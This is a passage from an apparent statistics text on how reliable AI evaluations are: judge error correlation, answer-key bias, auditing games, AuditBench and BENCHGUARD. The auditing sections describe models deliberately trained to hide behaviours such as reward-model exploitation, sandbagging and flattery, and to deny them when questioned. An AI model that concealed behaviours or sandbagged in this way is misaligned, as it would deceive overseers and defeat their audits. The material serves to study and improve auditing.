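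One partial solution is to measure difficulty on other models. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested every pair among 18 models in this way:

1. For each question, find the share of the other 16 models that got it wrong.
2. Estimate how each model's chance of failure rises with that share.
3. Multiply the two models' chances to get the expected rate of joint failure, and subtract it from what happened.
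4. Average the differences, giving more weight to questions that the other models found easy.

The nine judges' mistakes overlapped significantly, both within and across model families. AI judges were also worse at catching mistakes by models whose failures overlapped with their own. But on a separate mathematics test, this relationship was significant for only one of six weightings, so it needs replication.

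The accuracy of Kohli's panel is the same whether the cause is difficulty or shared error, but the choice of remedy depends on which it is. If the items are hard for everyone, adding other kinds of judge won't help, but if the models have learned the same mistakes, people or differently trained models could catch them.

The nine judges' mistakes overlap even on items that most people find clear. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges provided only 2.67 effective votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.30. But 36 of the 51 items that all nine got wrong were in the band with the most human disagreement. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people had chosen the winning label, so the ground truth for those items is doubtful.

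Kohli also estimated how many effective votes a panel of people would provide, by drawing ten of the human labels for each item. The results were 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, about twice as many as for the models. This comparison favours people because their own majority set the ground truth, so a misconception that most of them share counts as the correct answer. On AlphaNLI, which has two options, at most half of the people can be wrong on any item, while all nine models can be wrong.

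### One judge against nine

Kohli reports that the best single judge matches or beats the whole panel. The table includes a fourth dataset, RewardBench, in which judges choose the better of two responses.

| | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The "best judge" here is whichever one scored highest on the same 1,000 items, so its score includes some luck. On MNLI, the judges' scores have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and chance would produce a standard deviation of about 1.2 points even if the judges were equally good. About 77% of the winner's lead over the average judge should carry over to new items, by the formula for retesting high scorers in the lie-detection example. Its expected score would then be 70.8%, about a point below the panel's score instead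 of level with it.

The 6.5-point lead on SNLI is too large to be luck. If all nine judges were equally good, picking the highest score would inflate that score by only about 1.6 points. The same kind of luck could explain about one point of the 2.5-point lead on AlphaNLI and about one point of the 2.8-point lead on RewardBench.

A fair comparison would choose the judge on one half of the items and score it on the other:

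1. Split the 1,000 items at random into two halves.
2. Find the judge with the highest score on the first half.
3. Compare that judge with the panel on the second half.
4. Swap the halves, repeat with many random splits, and average the results.

The procedure allows a different judge to be chosen on each split because the claim is that a team can replace the panel by picking one judge from past results. Kohli also used split halves, but to check the null model rather than this claim. The procedure slightly understates what a team could achieve by choosing on all 1,000 items, because a choice based on 500 is less reliable.

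Picking the best judge also requires labelled items. A team without them might pick any of the nine, and on MNLI the average judge was right on 67.5% of items, 4.5 percentage points below the panel. A majority vote is therefore a sensible choice for such a team. More elaborate ways of combining the votes gained little, and the best of those that Kohli considered stable closed only 11% of the gap to an independent panel.

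### More accurate judges with more similar errors

Newer judges make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes seem to overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge the same 400 pairs of responses. The three were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they count as 1.4 independent votes. Five smaller models were right on 66% of these pairs, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

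Hossain and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of difficulty from the correlations among these three judges and three Gemini models. The average correlation was 0.465 before adjustment. It was 0.467 after adjusting for how hard the smaller models found each pair, but 0.28 after adjusting for how hard the other leading models found each pair. The result depends on which models define difficulty, as Jo and colleagues would expect.

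Errors in the ground truth are another possible cause, because a wrong label makes every judge that answered correctly look mistaken. Suppose judges choosing between two options each err independently on 3% of items, and 5% of the labels are wrong. Their measured accuracy would be 92.3% and their measured error correlation 0.59, close to the figures for GPT, Claude and Grok.

Hossain and colleagues checked for this by reversing labels at random, and reversing 10% of them raised the correlation only from 0.206 to 0.226. But the ten judges in this check were built from five small models, which make so many mistakes of their own that a few bad labels hardly matter. The labels also came from RewardBench 2, which Kohli had avoided because language models produced some of them.

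*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models to estimate quantities. An audit of its answer key flagged 5.5% of the items as possible label errors. Removing them changed the models' shared error only slightly, so bad labels were not the main cause of that error. But judges that are right 92% of the time disagree with the answer key only 8% of the time, so a similar share of wrong labels could account for most of their apparent mistakes. The majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was wrong on about 27 of the 400 pairs, few enough to check the labels by hand.

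Counting every vote as a separate observation is a mistake because of the overlap, whatever its cause. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs from one category of the test and checked whether the ten small-model judges preferred one set of responses. Each sample had 1,000 votes. The researchers found a significant difference in 79% of the samples when they treated all the votes as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

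### When the ground truth shares the mistakes

Shared mistakes distort a ranking most when the ground truth contains them too. Human labels are expensive, so researchers sometimes use a strong model's answers, or the consensus of several models, as the ground truth. An evaluator that makes the same mistakes is then marked correct.

Suppose a model's verdicts serve as the answer key for 1,000 items, each either faulty or sound. The model is wrong on 100 of them. Evaluator A is right on 85% of the items, and its errors are unrelated to the model's. Evaluator B is right on 80% but repeats 90 of the model's 100 mistakes.

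| | True accuracy | Mistakes shared with the key | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 15 | 78% |
| B | 80% | 90 | 88% |
| A perfect evaluator | 100% | 0 | 90% |
| A copy of the model | 90% | 100 | 100% |

B is 5 points worse than A but scores 10 points higher, and even a perfect evaluator would finish behind a copy of the model. With two possible verdicts, the score is

1 − a − m + 2b

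where a is the evaluator's true error rate, m is the key's error rate, and b is the share of items on which both are wrong. For B, this is 1 − 0.20 − 0.10 + 2 × 0.09, or 0.88.

The statistical methods in the earlier sections don't protect against mistakes shared with the answer key, because these bias the scores themselves. If A's and B's errors are otherwise unrelated, B's lead is nearly six standard errors in a paired comparison. Correlation among evaluators is a different problem, which changes how much luck to expect in a ranking.

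Kim and colleagues observed this effect when they used one model from each company as the answer key for other models. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the key. It also lowered the scores of more accurate models, because the key marked them wrong on questions that only they had answered correctly.

A consensus key has the same weakness. If a researcher kept only the 319 MNLI items on which Kohli's nine judges agreed, each of the nine would score 100% by construction, while an outside evaluator that was right on every item would score 90.9%.

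### What better ground truth costs

One remedy is to get labels from people who have not seen the models' verdicts. If there are only two possible verdicts, comparing two evaluators with McNemar's test requires labels only for the items on which they disagree, about 290 of the 1,000 in the example. A would be right on about 170 of these and B on 120, which gives a p-value below 0.01. We can tell from these labels which evaluator is better, but not how accurate either one is.

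Measuring how much judges' mistakes overlap takes more labels. Hossain and colleagues suggest labelling about 100 representative items to estimate each judge's accuracy and the correlation between judges. That may be enough for weak judges, but a judge with 92% accuracy would make only about eight mistakes on 100 items, too few to show reliably whether other judges make the same ones.

Human labels also contain mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that judges trained on human evaluations inherit the annotators' biases and inconsistencies, so some of their mistakes may also appear in a human answer key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge, which agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The paper could not determine whether this came from errors shared by both kinds of judge or from unwritten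 conventions that the human raters followed.

The other remedy is to plant faults in sound items. The researcher then knows where each planted fault is without relying on anyone's verdict, and can measure the hit rate directly. The main drawback is that planted faults may not resemble natural ones. The winning deepfake detectors, for instance, did much better on fakes the organisers had made than on clips from the internet.

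Planted faults also leave the false-alarm rate uncertain. An item assumed to be sound may have a real fault that nobody planted, and an evaluator that finds it is penalised for a false alarm. Someone therefore has to check the sound items, or at least those that evaluators flag. If a language model writes the faults, related models may find them unusually easy or hard to spot. Having people write the faults, or using several unrelated models, reduces this risk but takes more work.

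## AI auditors searching for planted behaviours

To test auditors of language models, researchers usually train a model to do something undesirable and to deny it, then see whether the auditors can find out what it does. This is called an auditing game. Each test item is a whole model, which takes far more work to make than a question or a video clip, so auditing games have few items. Letting each auditor play many times only partly makes up for this.

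### Games with one model or five

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The errors were invented, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and *Diff Mining* (2026) puts their number at 52. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only chat with the model, while the others also had its weights and training data.

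This result provides almost no evidence about which team was better. If all four had the same 75% chance of success, exactly three would succeed in 42% of such games. The team with the least access was the one that failed, but if access made no difference and exactly one team failed, it would be that team one time in four. Three successes out of four give a 95% interval of 19% to 99% for how often such teams would succeed on this one model. A paired test would need at least six models to show at the 5% level that one team is better than another, and with only six, the better team would have to succeed on all of them while the other failed on all of them.

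In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can play the same game repeatedly without remembering the answer. The agent solved the Marks game in 13% of runs. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and an outer loop combined their findings.

The pooled system found the objective three times as often, but this could happen without any agent in it being better at detection. If runs are independent, each has a 13% chance of success, and someone can recognise a correct answer, at least one of four runs will succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten will succeed 75% of the time. A fair comparison would therefore give the pooled system and the single agent the same total number of attempts. Bricken and colleagues pooled the runs because single agents tended to fixate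 on early hypotheses, but pooling can fix this only if different agents fixate on different hypotheses.

In December 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported on a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify which ones did but could not do so reliably. Further training brought out the full ability of the sandbagging models, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so using it to detect sandbagging risked false alarms.

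The Taylor game could reveal false alarms because some of its models were sound, whereas the Marks game had only one model, which was faulty. But five models are too few for a high or low score to prove much. A team that flipped a coin for each model would classify all five correctly one time in 32. *Diff Mining* mentions an auditing team that classified only one of five models correctly, and coin flips would give a score that low or lower 19% of the time.

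### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of 56 target models for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and planted each one in four copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B.

Two of the four copies learned the behaviour from example conversations, and the other two from invented documents that describe a model with that behaviour. One copy in each pair was then mildly trained not to confess, and the other was trained more strongly with a method called KTO. The document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this second stage and about 2% after KTO.

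The auditor is an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with the target, keeps a log of its hypotheses and then submits up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every target in each of 13 set-ups. In the default set-up the agent can only chat, and each of the others adds one tool.

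The most successful tools are those the benchmark calls "scaffolded", in which a helper model writes many different prompts and sends them all to the target. Another tool supplies transcripts from Petri, an open-source program in which one model tests the target in simulated conversations and another scores them. The latest results for three of the 13 set-ups are below, with the number of successful runs calculated from the percentages.

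| Set-up | Success rate | Successful runs out of 896 |
|---|---|---|
| Best scaffolded tool | 58.0% | 520 |
| Default agent | 35.5% | 318 |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% | 277 |

In the first version of the results, from March 2026, the default agent's rate was about 37%, and two scaffolded tools were already ahead, at more than 50%.

### What 896 runs are worth

If the default agent's 896 runs were independent, its success rate would have a standard error of √(0.355 × 0.645/896), or 1.6 percentage points. But the agent searched for each behaviour in 64 runs, and some behaviours are much easier to find than others. It found Animal Welfare, a reluctance to give information that might help someone harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs. It found Defer-To-Users, a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, in only 17.

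Suppose any two runs on the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula for effective sample size, each run then counts as 1/(1 + 63 × 0.3) of an independent run, and all 896 together count as 45. The standard error rises to 7.1 points, more than four times the first figure.

A single correlation is still too simple, because two runs on the same target have more in common than two runs on different copies with the same behaviour. With B behaviours, V copies of each and R runs per copy, the variance of the success rate is

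s_b/B + s_v/(BV) + s_r/(BVR)

where s_b is the variance between behaviours, s_v the variance between copies with the same behaviour and s_r the variance between runs on the same copy. Suppose these make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the total variance, which is 0.355 × 0.645, or 0.229. The table shows what different designs would achieve.

| Behaviours | Copies of each | Runs per copy | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
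|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 1 | 56 | 8.8 |
| 14 | 4 | 4 | 224 | 8.1 |
| 14 | 4 | 16 | 896 | 7.9 |
| 56 | 4 | 4 | 896 | 4.0 |

Under these assumptions, cutting three-quarters of the runs would barely reduce precision. Spreading the same 896 runs over four times as many behaviours would halve the standard error, but would require training another 168 models.

If a researcher treats the 14 behaviours as fixed, as in the radiology example, and makes a claim only about these 56 models, the standard error falls to 1.0 point. The repeated runs are useful for this narrower claim and for showing which tools work on which targets. However, few people want to audit these 56 models, because their planted behaviours are already known.

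### One tool, opposite effects

Even a paired comparison of two set-ups depends on which behaviours the benchmark contains if a tool helps with some and hinders with others, as the Petri transcripts did:

| | Default agent | With Petri transcripts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 | −23 |
| Defer-To-Users | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 | +24 |
| All 14 behaviours | 318 of 896 | 277 of 896 | −41 |

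Luck in individual runs can't plausibly explain either of the first two differences, since each is more than four standard errors if the runs on a behaviour are independent. The agent's logs show a possible cause. Agents that read the Petri summaries sent the target only about a third as many messages as the default agent. In half of these runs, they used the messages to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the default agent almost never raised. They found some behaviours that the summaries pointed to but missed others that they would have found by chatting with the target.

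The choice of scenarios also put Petri at a disadvantage. Sheshadri and colleagues used its default scenarios, most of which give the target an opportunity for sabotage, and they note that these scenarios fit the list of behaviours poorly. The 30.9% therefore applies only to one agent reading the output of one set of scenarios, and scenarios written with these behaviours in mind might produce a much higher figure.

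The 16 runs on a target also share a source of luck that repeating them can't reveal, because they all used the same 50 conversations. Petri held about 318 conversations with each target, and the agent saw the 50 that a judge model had rated most concerning or bizarre. If those 50 happened to contain no sign of the planted behaviour, all 16 runs were at a disadvantage. Measuring this luck would require new Petri conversations.

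### The sign-flip test

A sign-flip test shows whether a difference between two set-ups could be luck in which behaviours the benchmark contains. It is the name-swapping test from the first section, with whole behaviours in place of single items:

1. For each behaviour, subtract the number of successful runs in one set-up from the number in the other.
2. Add up the 14 differences.
3. Give every difference a plus or a minus sign at random and add them up again. If neither set-up is better in general, a behaviour that favoured one of them could as easily have favoured the other.
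4. Do this for all 2^14, or 16,384, combinations of signs. The p-value is the share of them with a total at least as far from zero as the real one.

The test does not assume a normal distribution or need an estimate of the correlation between runs, because all 64 runs on a behaviour change sign together. With 14 behaviours, the smallest p-value it can give is 2/16,384, or about 0.0001, however many runs there are. With five behaviours the smallest is 0.06, so the test could never find a significant difference at the 5% level.

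Two of the 14 differences between Petri and the default agent are enough to rule out a significant result. The 14 differences add up to −41. In half of all combinations of signs, the differences for Animal Welfare and Defer-To-Users have the same sign and add up to 47 in one direction. The total is then at least 41 in that direction unless the other twelve add up to more than 6 in the opposite one, which happens at most half the time. The p-value is therefore at least 0.25, whatever the results on the other twelve behaviours.

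Treating the runs as independent would have led to a different conclusion, because the 4.6-point gap would then have a standard error of 2.2 points and a p-value of 0.04. That calculation is valid for the narrow claim that these transcripts made this agent worse on these 56 models, but it gives no good reason to expect the same on a new set of behaviours.

The best tool's lead over the default agent is much larger, at 202 runs or 22.5 points. This lead is more convincing if it comes from many behaviours. Suppose the tool gained 20 runs on each of eleven behaviours and lost 6 on each of the other three. There are 16,384 ways to assign signs to these differences, and the total reaches 202 in either direction only in the 16 where the eleven large differences share a sign, so the p-value is 0.001. If the tool instead gained 40 or 41 runs on each of five behaviours and tied on the other nine,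 the p-value would be 2/32, or 0.06.

These patterns are invented, and the real one probably lies between them. The default agent finds flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion very reliably, so a tool has little room to improve there. On other behaviours the gains are large. For example, one target gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which the default agent rarely notices. A scaffolded tool that makes the target write the user's messages exposed this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one copy of the target and 14 of 16 on another, because the target often wrote as an Anthropic researcher.

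### Choosing the best of many

The tool that scored 58.0% is the best of twelve, so its score probably includes some luck. The Petri figures give a rough idea of how much. The differences on Animal Welfare and Defer-To-Users alone imply a standard error of about 4 points for the Petri comparison, even if the other twelve behaviours all showed the same small difference. If twelve tools were equally good and the difference between any two had a standard error of 4 points, the best score would on average be about 5 points above that tool's true level. With a standard error of 8 points, it would be about 9 points above. Both amounts are well below 22.5 points.

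The results are quite different on the hardest targets, the 14 models that learned their behaviour from conversations and then went through KTO. The average success rate across tools there is 22.2%. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than no tool, and the best improved on the default agent by only 2.1 points, or about five runs in 224. If all twelve tools were exactly as good as the default agent and runs were independent, we would expect the best tool to lead by about 4.5 points through luck. If only 40% of the variance is luck in the runs, we would expect a lead of about 3 points. So there is no evidence that any of the tools helps on these targets.

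Striking examples can also be due to luck when they are selected from many comparisons. On one copy of a model that argues against AI regulation, the default agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the target's internal activity into features that people can label, it succeeded in 8 of 16. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.016 for this difference, but the benchmark offers 12 tools on 56 targets, or 672 such comparisons, and about five of them could show an advantage this large by luck alone. The scaffolded version of prefilling, which writes the start of the target's answers for it, succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model. The p-value for that result is about one in a million, which remains significant after multiplying by 672 to correct for the number of comparisons.

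A tool's score can also understate what the tool can do. Agents that could ask the target to continue a piece of raw text did not use this option in two-thirds of runs, so those runs were effectively extra runs of the default agent. If the tool added 15 points whenever an agent used it, the measured gain would be only 5 points, which is hard to tell from zero with 14 behaviours. The scaffolded version of the same tool is much more successful, partly because the agent has less to do.

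The scaffolded tools have two advantages besides a better technique, though. A single call sends 20 or 100 prompts to the target, so agents using them see far more of its behaviour than an agent that chats with it message by message. The helper model that writes the prompts also gets a hint, missing from the auditing agent's own instructions, that the planted behaviour isn't toxic but relates to more general AI safety concerns. Giving the default agent the same hint and the same number of prompts would show how much of the 22.5 points comes from these two advantages.

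Tuning is a smaller concern. The researchers used 12 of the 56 targets to choose settings for several tools that read or alter the target's internal activity, such as how strongly to push a model towards honesty. If this raised a tool's success by 10 points on those 12, its average over all 56 would rise by 2.1 points. None of these tools came first, so tuning doesn't cast doubt on the winner's rank, but comparisons between these tools and newer methods should leave out the 12 targets.

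### Ten guesses and an AI grader

An agent can also score well by guessing. It has ten attempts in each run, and its instructions encourage it to use nearly all of them if it has enough plausible candidates. Some of the planted behaviours are obvious guesses for anyone who knows language models, such as flattery, agreeing with mistaken users, inventing citations and encouraging emotional attachment.

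An auditor could submit the same ten guesses every time without ever contacting the target. If five of those guesses matched behaviours on the list, it would succeed on every target with one of those five behaviours and score 5/14, or 35.7%, slightly above the default agent's 35.5%.

The default agent did not get its score this way, and the differences between the four kinds of training give some idea of how much guessing could contribute. An auditor that never examines its target would have the same success rate on each kind, because all four contain the same 14 behaviours. But the average across tools ranges from 22.2% on the hardest kind to 51.3% on the easiest. Unless looking at the hardest targets led agents away from guesses they would otherwise have made, guessing explains at most about 22 points on average, and at least 29 points on the easiest kind came from something the agents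 saw.

This limit applies to the average, so guessing could still distort the results on particular behaviours. When agents read Petri's summaries of a model that becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, they often reported sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and missed the planted behaviour. Sycophancy is the wrong answer for that model but close to the right one for Defer-To-Users. If the summaries make agents more likely to report sycophancy for every target, they will raise the score on Defer-To-Users even when the agents have learned nothing about the model they are auditing. This may explain some of the rise from 17 to 41 successes.

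The AI grader adds to the problem because it has ten chances per run to accept a wrong guess. If it wrongly accepts 1% of guesses, and its mistakes are independent, 9.6% of runs without a correct guess will still count as successes. The grader is instructed to reject vague answers, which should reduce these mistakes. If it were equally lenient towards every set-up, all the scores would rise without their order changing much. But a tool that makes agents write broader guesses, or more of them, would benefit more from this leniency than other tools.

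Two simple changes would make the scores easier to interpret. The agent could rank its guesses, which would let researchers report how often its first guess was right as well as how often any of the ten was. People could also check a random sample of the grader's verdicts without knowing which tool the agent had used.

### Measuring the guesses

The most direct way to measure guessing is to run the same agent on a model with nothing planted in it:

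1. Take the unaltered Llama model and give it the same fictional name and company as the targets.
2. Tell the agent, as in the real runs, that the model has a planted behaviour, and let it investigate with the same tool for the same length of time.
3. Have the grader compare the agent's ten guesses with each of the 14 behaviours in turn.
4. Repeat this many times for each tool. The share of runs that match a behaviour is the guess rate for that tool and behaviour.
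5. Subtract the guess rate from the success rate on the models that do have the behaviour.

The guess rate serves as a false-alarm rate, which AuditBench otherwise lacks because all its targets are faulty and the agent knows it. Agents with Petri transcripts have a success rate of 64% on the real targets, compared with 27% for default agents. Suppose that on the unaltered model, agents with transcripts named something like Defer-To-Users in 50% of runs and default agents did so in 10%. Subtracting these guess rates would leave 14 and 17 points, and the apparent advantage of the transcripts would be gone.

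Another version needs no new runs. For any behaviour and tool, there are 832 runs on targets with one of the other 13 behaviours, and each run has a list of guesses. Grading those lists against the original behaviour shows how often agents name it when it isn't there. This slightly underestimates the rate of lucky guesses if agents use some of their ten guesses on the behaviour they did find.

Neither version separates guesses from real findings about the original model. Llama 3.3 may well be somewhat sycophantic without extra training, and the researchers did not remove such faults. If it is, an agent that reports sycophancy is describing the target accurately. Subtracting the guess rate is still correct if the aim is to measure how well agents find planted behaviours.

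Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to score how strongly each target showed its planted behaviour, and all 56 targets scored above the original, unaltered Llama. This shows that the behaviours were there to find, which the test requires, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would have named a behaviour even if it had not been planted.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) goes further in using models without planted behaviours as controls. Its method trains a model towards a suspected behaviour while changing only 3% to 25% of the model's parameters. Models that already have the behaviour hidden then show it more readily than models that don't. The paper tests this on five pairs of models that differ only in whether they have the behaviour, and then compares seven AuditBench models with Qwen3-14B, which lacks the planted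 behaviours. The method separated all seven from the control, and random guessing would have a 1 in 128 chance of getting all seven comparisons right.

This method controls for false alarms, but the auditor has to name the behaviour before the test begins. It therefore suits the later stage of an audit, when the auditor has a list of suspicions and needs to check which are justified. It could complement an agent that submits ten guesses, as long as it raises few false alarms on the nine or more that are wrong.

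### Newer methods on the same targets

Other recent methods search for differences between a target and the model it came from. *Diff Mining* compares the probabilities that the two models give to each next word across a fixed collection of text, and looks for words that the extra training made more likely. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested two methods of this kind on all 56 AuditBench models. One did substantially better than earlier methods on the models trained with documents, but barely better than the baseline on those trained with conversations. The other performed about as well and can also work without the original model, by comparing the target with a copy of itself that has been given a safety prompt.

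As in the deepfake contest, the average depends on the mix of items. A method that adds 30 points on the document-trained half and nothing on the other half gains 15 points on average. Nobody yet knows which kind of training best imitates how an undesirable behaviour would arise by accident, so separate results for each kind are more informative than the average.

Comparing a target with the original model may also work better on AuditBench than elsewhere. The AuditBench targets differ from ordinary Llama mainly in the planted behaviour, and such narrow training tends to leave clear traces inside a model. A commercial model goes through many kinds of training, and most of the differences a comparison found would be intended.

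As more research teams develop methods on the same 56 public models, luck will account for more of the best published score. This kind of reuse did little harm in the Kaggle contests, but the largest had many thousands of test items, while AuditBench has 14 behaviours. Its developers have released the code for planting behaviours along with the models, so a team with a promising new tool can test it on a few new models trained to have behaviours nobody has used before.

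## Five AI auditors looking for faults in the same benchmark

AuditBench's developers planted every behaviour themselves, so they knew what each auditor should find. Most real faults get into a system by accident, and nobody has a complete list of them. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *BENCHGUARD*, where five language models audited two benchmarks for AI agents.

The auditors were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each task, the model reads the instructions, the reference solution, the scoring script and a description of the software environment, then lists possible faults. A typical fault is a choice left out of the instructions. One task is to find how gene length correlates with expression in protein-coding genes, but the reference program first drops every gene whose counts add up to less than ten. An agent that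 keeps those genes may get a different answer and fail.

### Matching findings to known issues

The main test used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis. The biology company Phylo had reviewed these tasks with domain experts and revised 17 of them. Tu and colleagues, some of whom work at Phylo, split the revisions into 24 issues that could each be fixed separately. Of these, 21 involved missing or ambiguous information in the question.

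Gemini 3.0 Flash, one of the five auditors, also served as the judge, comparing each auditor's findings on a task with each known issue in that task. A match is exact if a single fix would resolve both the finding and the known issue, and partial if the finding points to the right area but misses the precise problem. The judge was instructed to choose the more generous verdict when in doubt. The counts for the revised tasks below were calculated from the published percentages.

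| Auditor | Findings on all 50 tasks | Findings on the 17 revised tasks | Exact matches out of 24 | Exact or partial matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 | 31 | 13 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 102 | 43 | 12 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 114 | 42 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 17 | 9 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 30 | 8 | 14 |
| All five together | 383 | 163 | 20 | 23 |

### What 24 issues can settle

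Opus found the most issues, 54%, but its 95% Wilson interval, which suits small tests, runs from 35% to 72%. Sonnet found the fewest, and its interval runs from 18% to 53%.

Luck alone would produce much the same scores. The five auditors averaged 10.6 exact matches. If they were all equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.2, we would expect a standard deviation of about 2.2 matches and a top score of about 13. The actual standard deviation was 2.1, and the top auditor had 13 matches.

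The paper does not show which auditor matched which BIXBench issue, but the totals show that no two auditors can differ significantly at the 5% level on the exact McNemar test. The test uses only the issues that one auditor in a pair matched and the other missed. The largest gap, between Opus and Sonnet, is five issues. Even if Opus matched everything that Sonnet did, the split would be 5 to 0 and the p-value 0.06. The mid-p test would give 0.03 in that case, which would not be significant after correction for the ten pairwise comparisons. Opus matched one more issue than GPT-5.4, so their split must be 1 to 0, 2 to 1, 3 to 2 or similar, and the exact test gives each of these a p-value of 1.

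Tu and colleagues do give results for each fault on the other benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, where the auditors also saw an agent's attempt at each task. Opus matched 11 of the 12 known faults and GPT-5.4 matched 10. Opus matched two that GPT-5.4 missed and missed one that GPT-5.4 matched, so the p-value is again 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched seven. It missed five that Opus matched and matched one that Opus missed, for a p-value of 0.22. The 12 faults were found through the auditing and then confirmed by the benchmark's authors. A fault that every auditor missed could not be on the list, so the scores are probably too high.

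In a second run on BIXBench, each prompt also included a summary of an agent's attempt. Opus fell from 13 exact matches to 8, while Gemini 3.0 Flash rose from 11 to 16 and took first place. The summaries may have helped Gemini and distracted Opus, but a change of five issues is too small to be significant on the exact test.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran their own auditor on the same 24 issues, using Opus 4.6 and the same method of judging matches. The auditor matched 15, which they present as an improvement on 13. A lead of two issues has an exact p-value of at least 0.5.

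### Intervals for very small tests

The usual standard error relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent observations roughly follow a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how well this approximation works on small tests. They drew true accuracies at random, simulated results on 3 to 100 items, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap interval also fell short of 95%.

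The normal formula fails because it estimates the noise from the observed score. As the score approaches 0% or 100%, √(p(1−p)/n) shrinks towards zero, so an auditor with a lucky high score also gets an interval that is too narrow. The bootstrap has the same weakness, because resampling from all-correct results always produces another perfect score.

| 95% interval | 13 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
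|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 34% to 74% | 88% to 104% | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap | 33% to 75% | 88% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 35% to 72% | 80% to 99% | 86% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 33% to 74% | 79% to 100% | 86% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 35% to 72% | 80% to 99% | 86% to 100% |

The methods give nearly the same result for scores close to 50%, so Opus's score would look inconclusive with any of them. They differ for high scores, such as Flash's 23 exact or partial matches.

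The Wilson interval includes every true rate p that satisfies

|observed share − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

The noise is now calculated from the rate being tested instead of the observed rate, so the interval keeps a sensible width when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It includes every rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a score as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a score as low or lower. This guarantees at least 95% coverage but usually makes the interval wider than necessary.

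The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all true rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After s matches and f misses, the true rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or the Wilson interval for a single score.

The Bayesian approach can also give the probability that one auditor is better than another. If we treat their scores as independent, there is about a 61% probability that Opus has a higher true rate than GPT-5.4, and about a 93% probability that it has a higher true rate than Sonnet. The 93% is too high, because we chose to compare Opus and Sonnet after seeing that they had the highest and lowest of the five scores.

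All these intervals treat the 24 issues as independent, but the issues come from only 17 tasks. If issues in the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the 24 provide about as much information as 20 independent issues. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups produced intervals with the right coverage on small tests.

### What the union adds

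Together, the auditors matched 20 issues exactly. If their errors were independent, the chance that all five would miss an issue would be the product of their miss rates:

11/24 × 12/24 × 13/24 × 15/24 × 16/24 = 0.052

They would then miss about 1.2 of the 24 issues and match 22.8. The table compares the full overlap with what independence predicts.

| Issues matched exactly by | Real auditors | Independent auditors |
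|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.2 |
| One | 5 | 5.1 |
| Two | 4 | 8.3 |
| Three or more | 11 | 9.4 |

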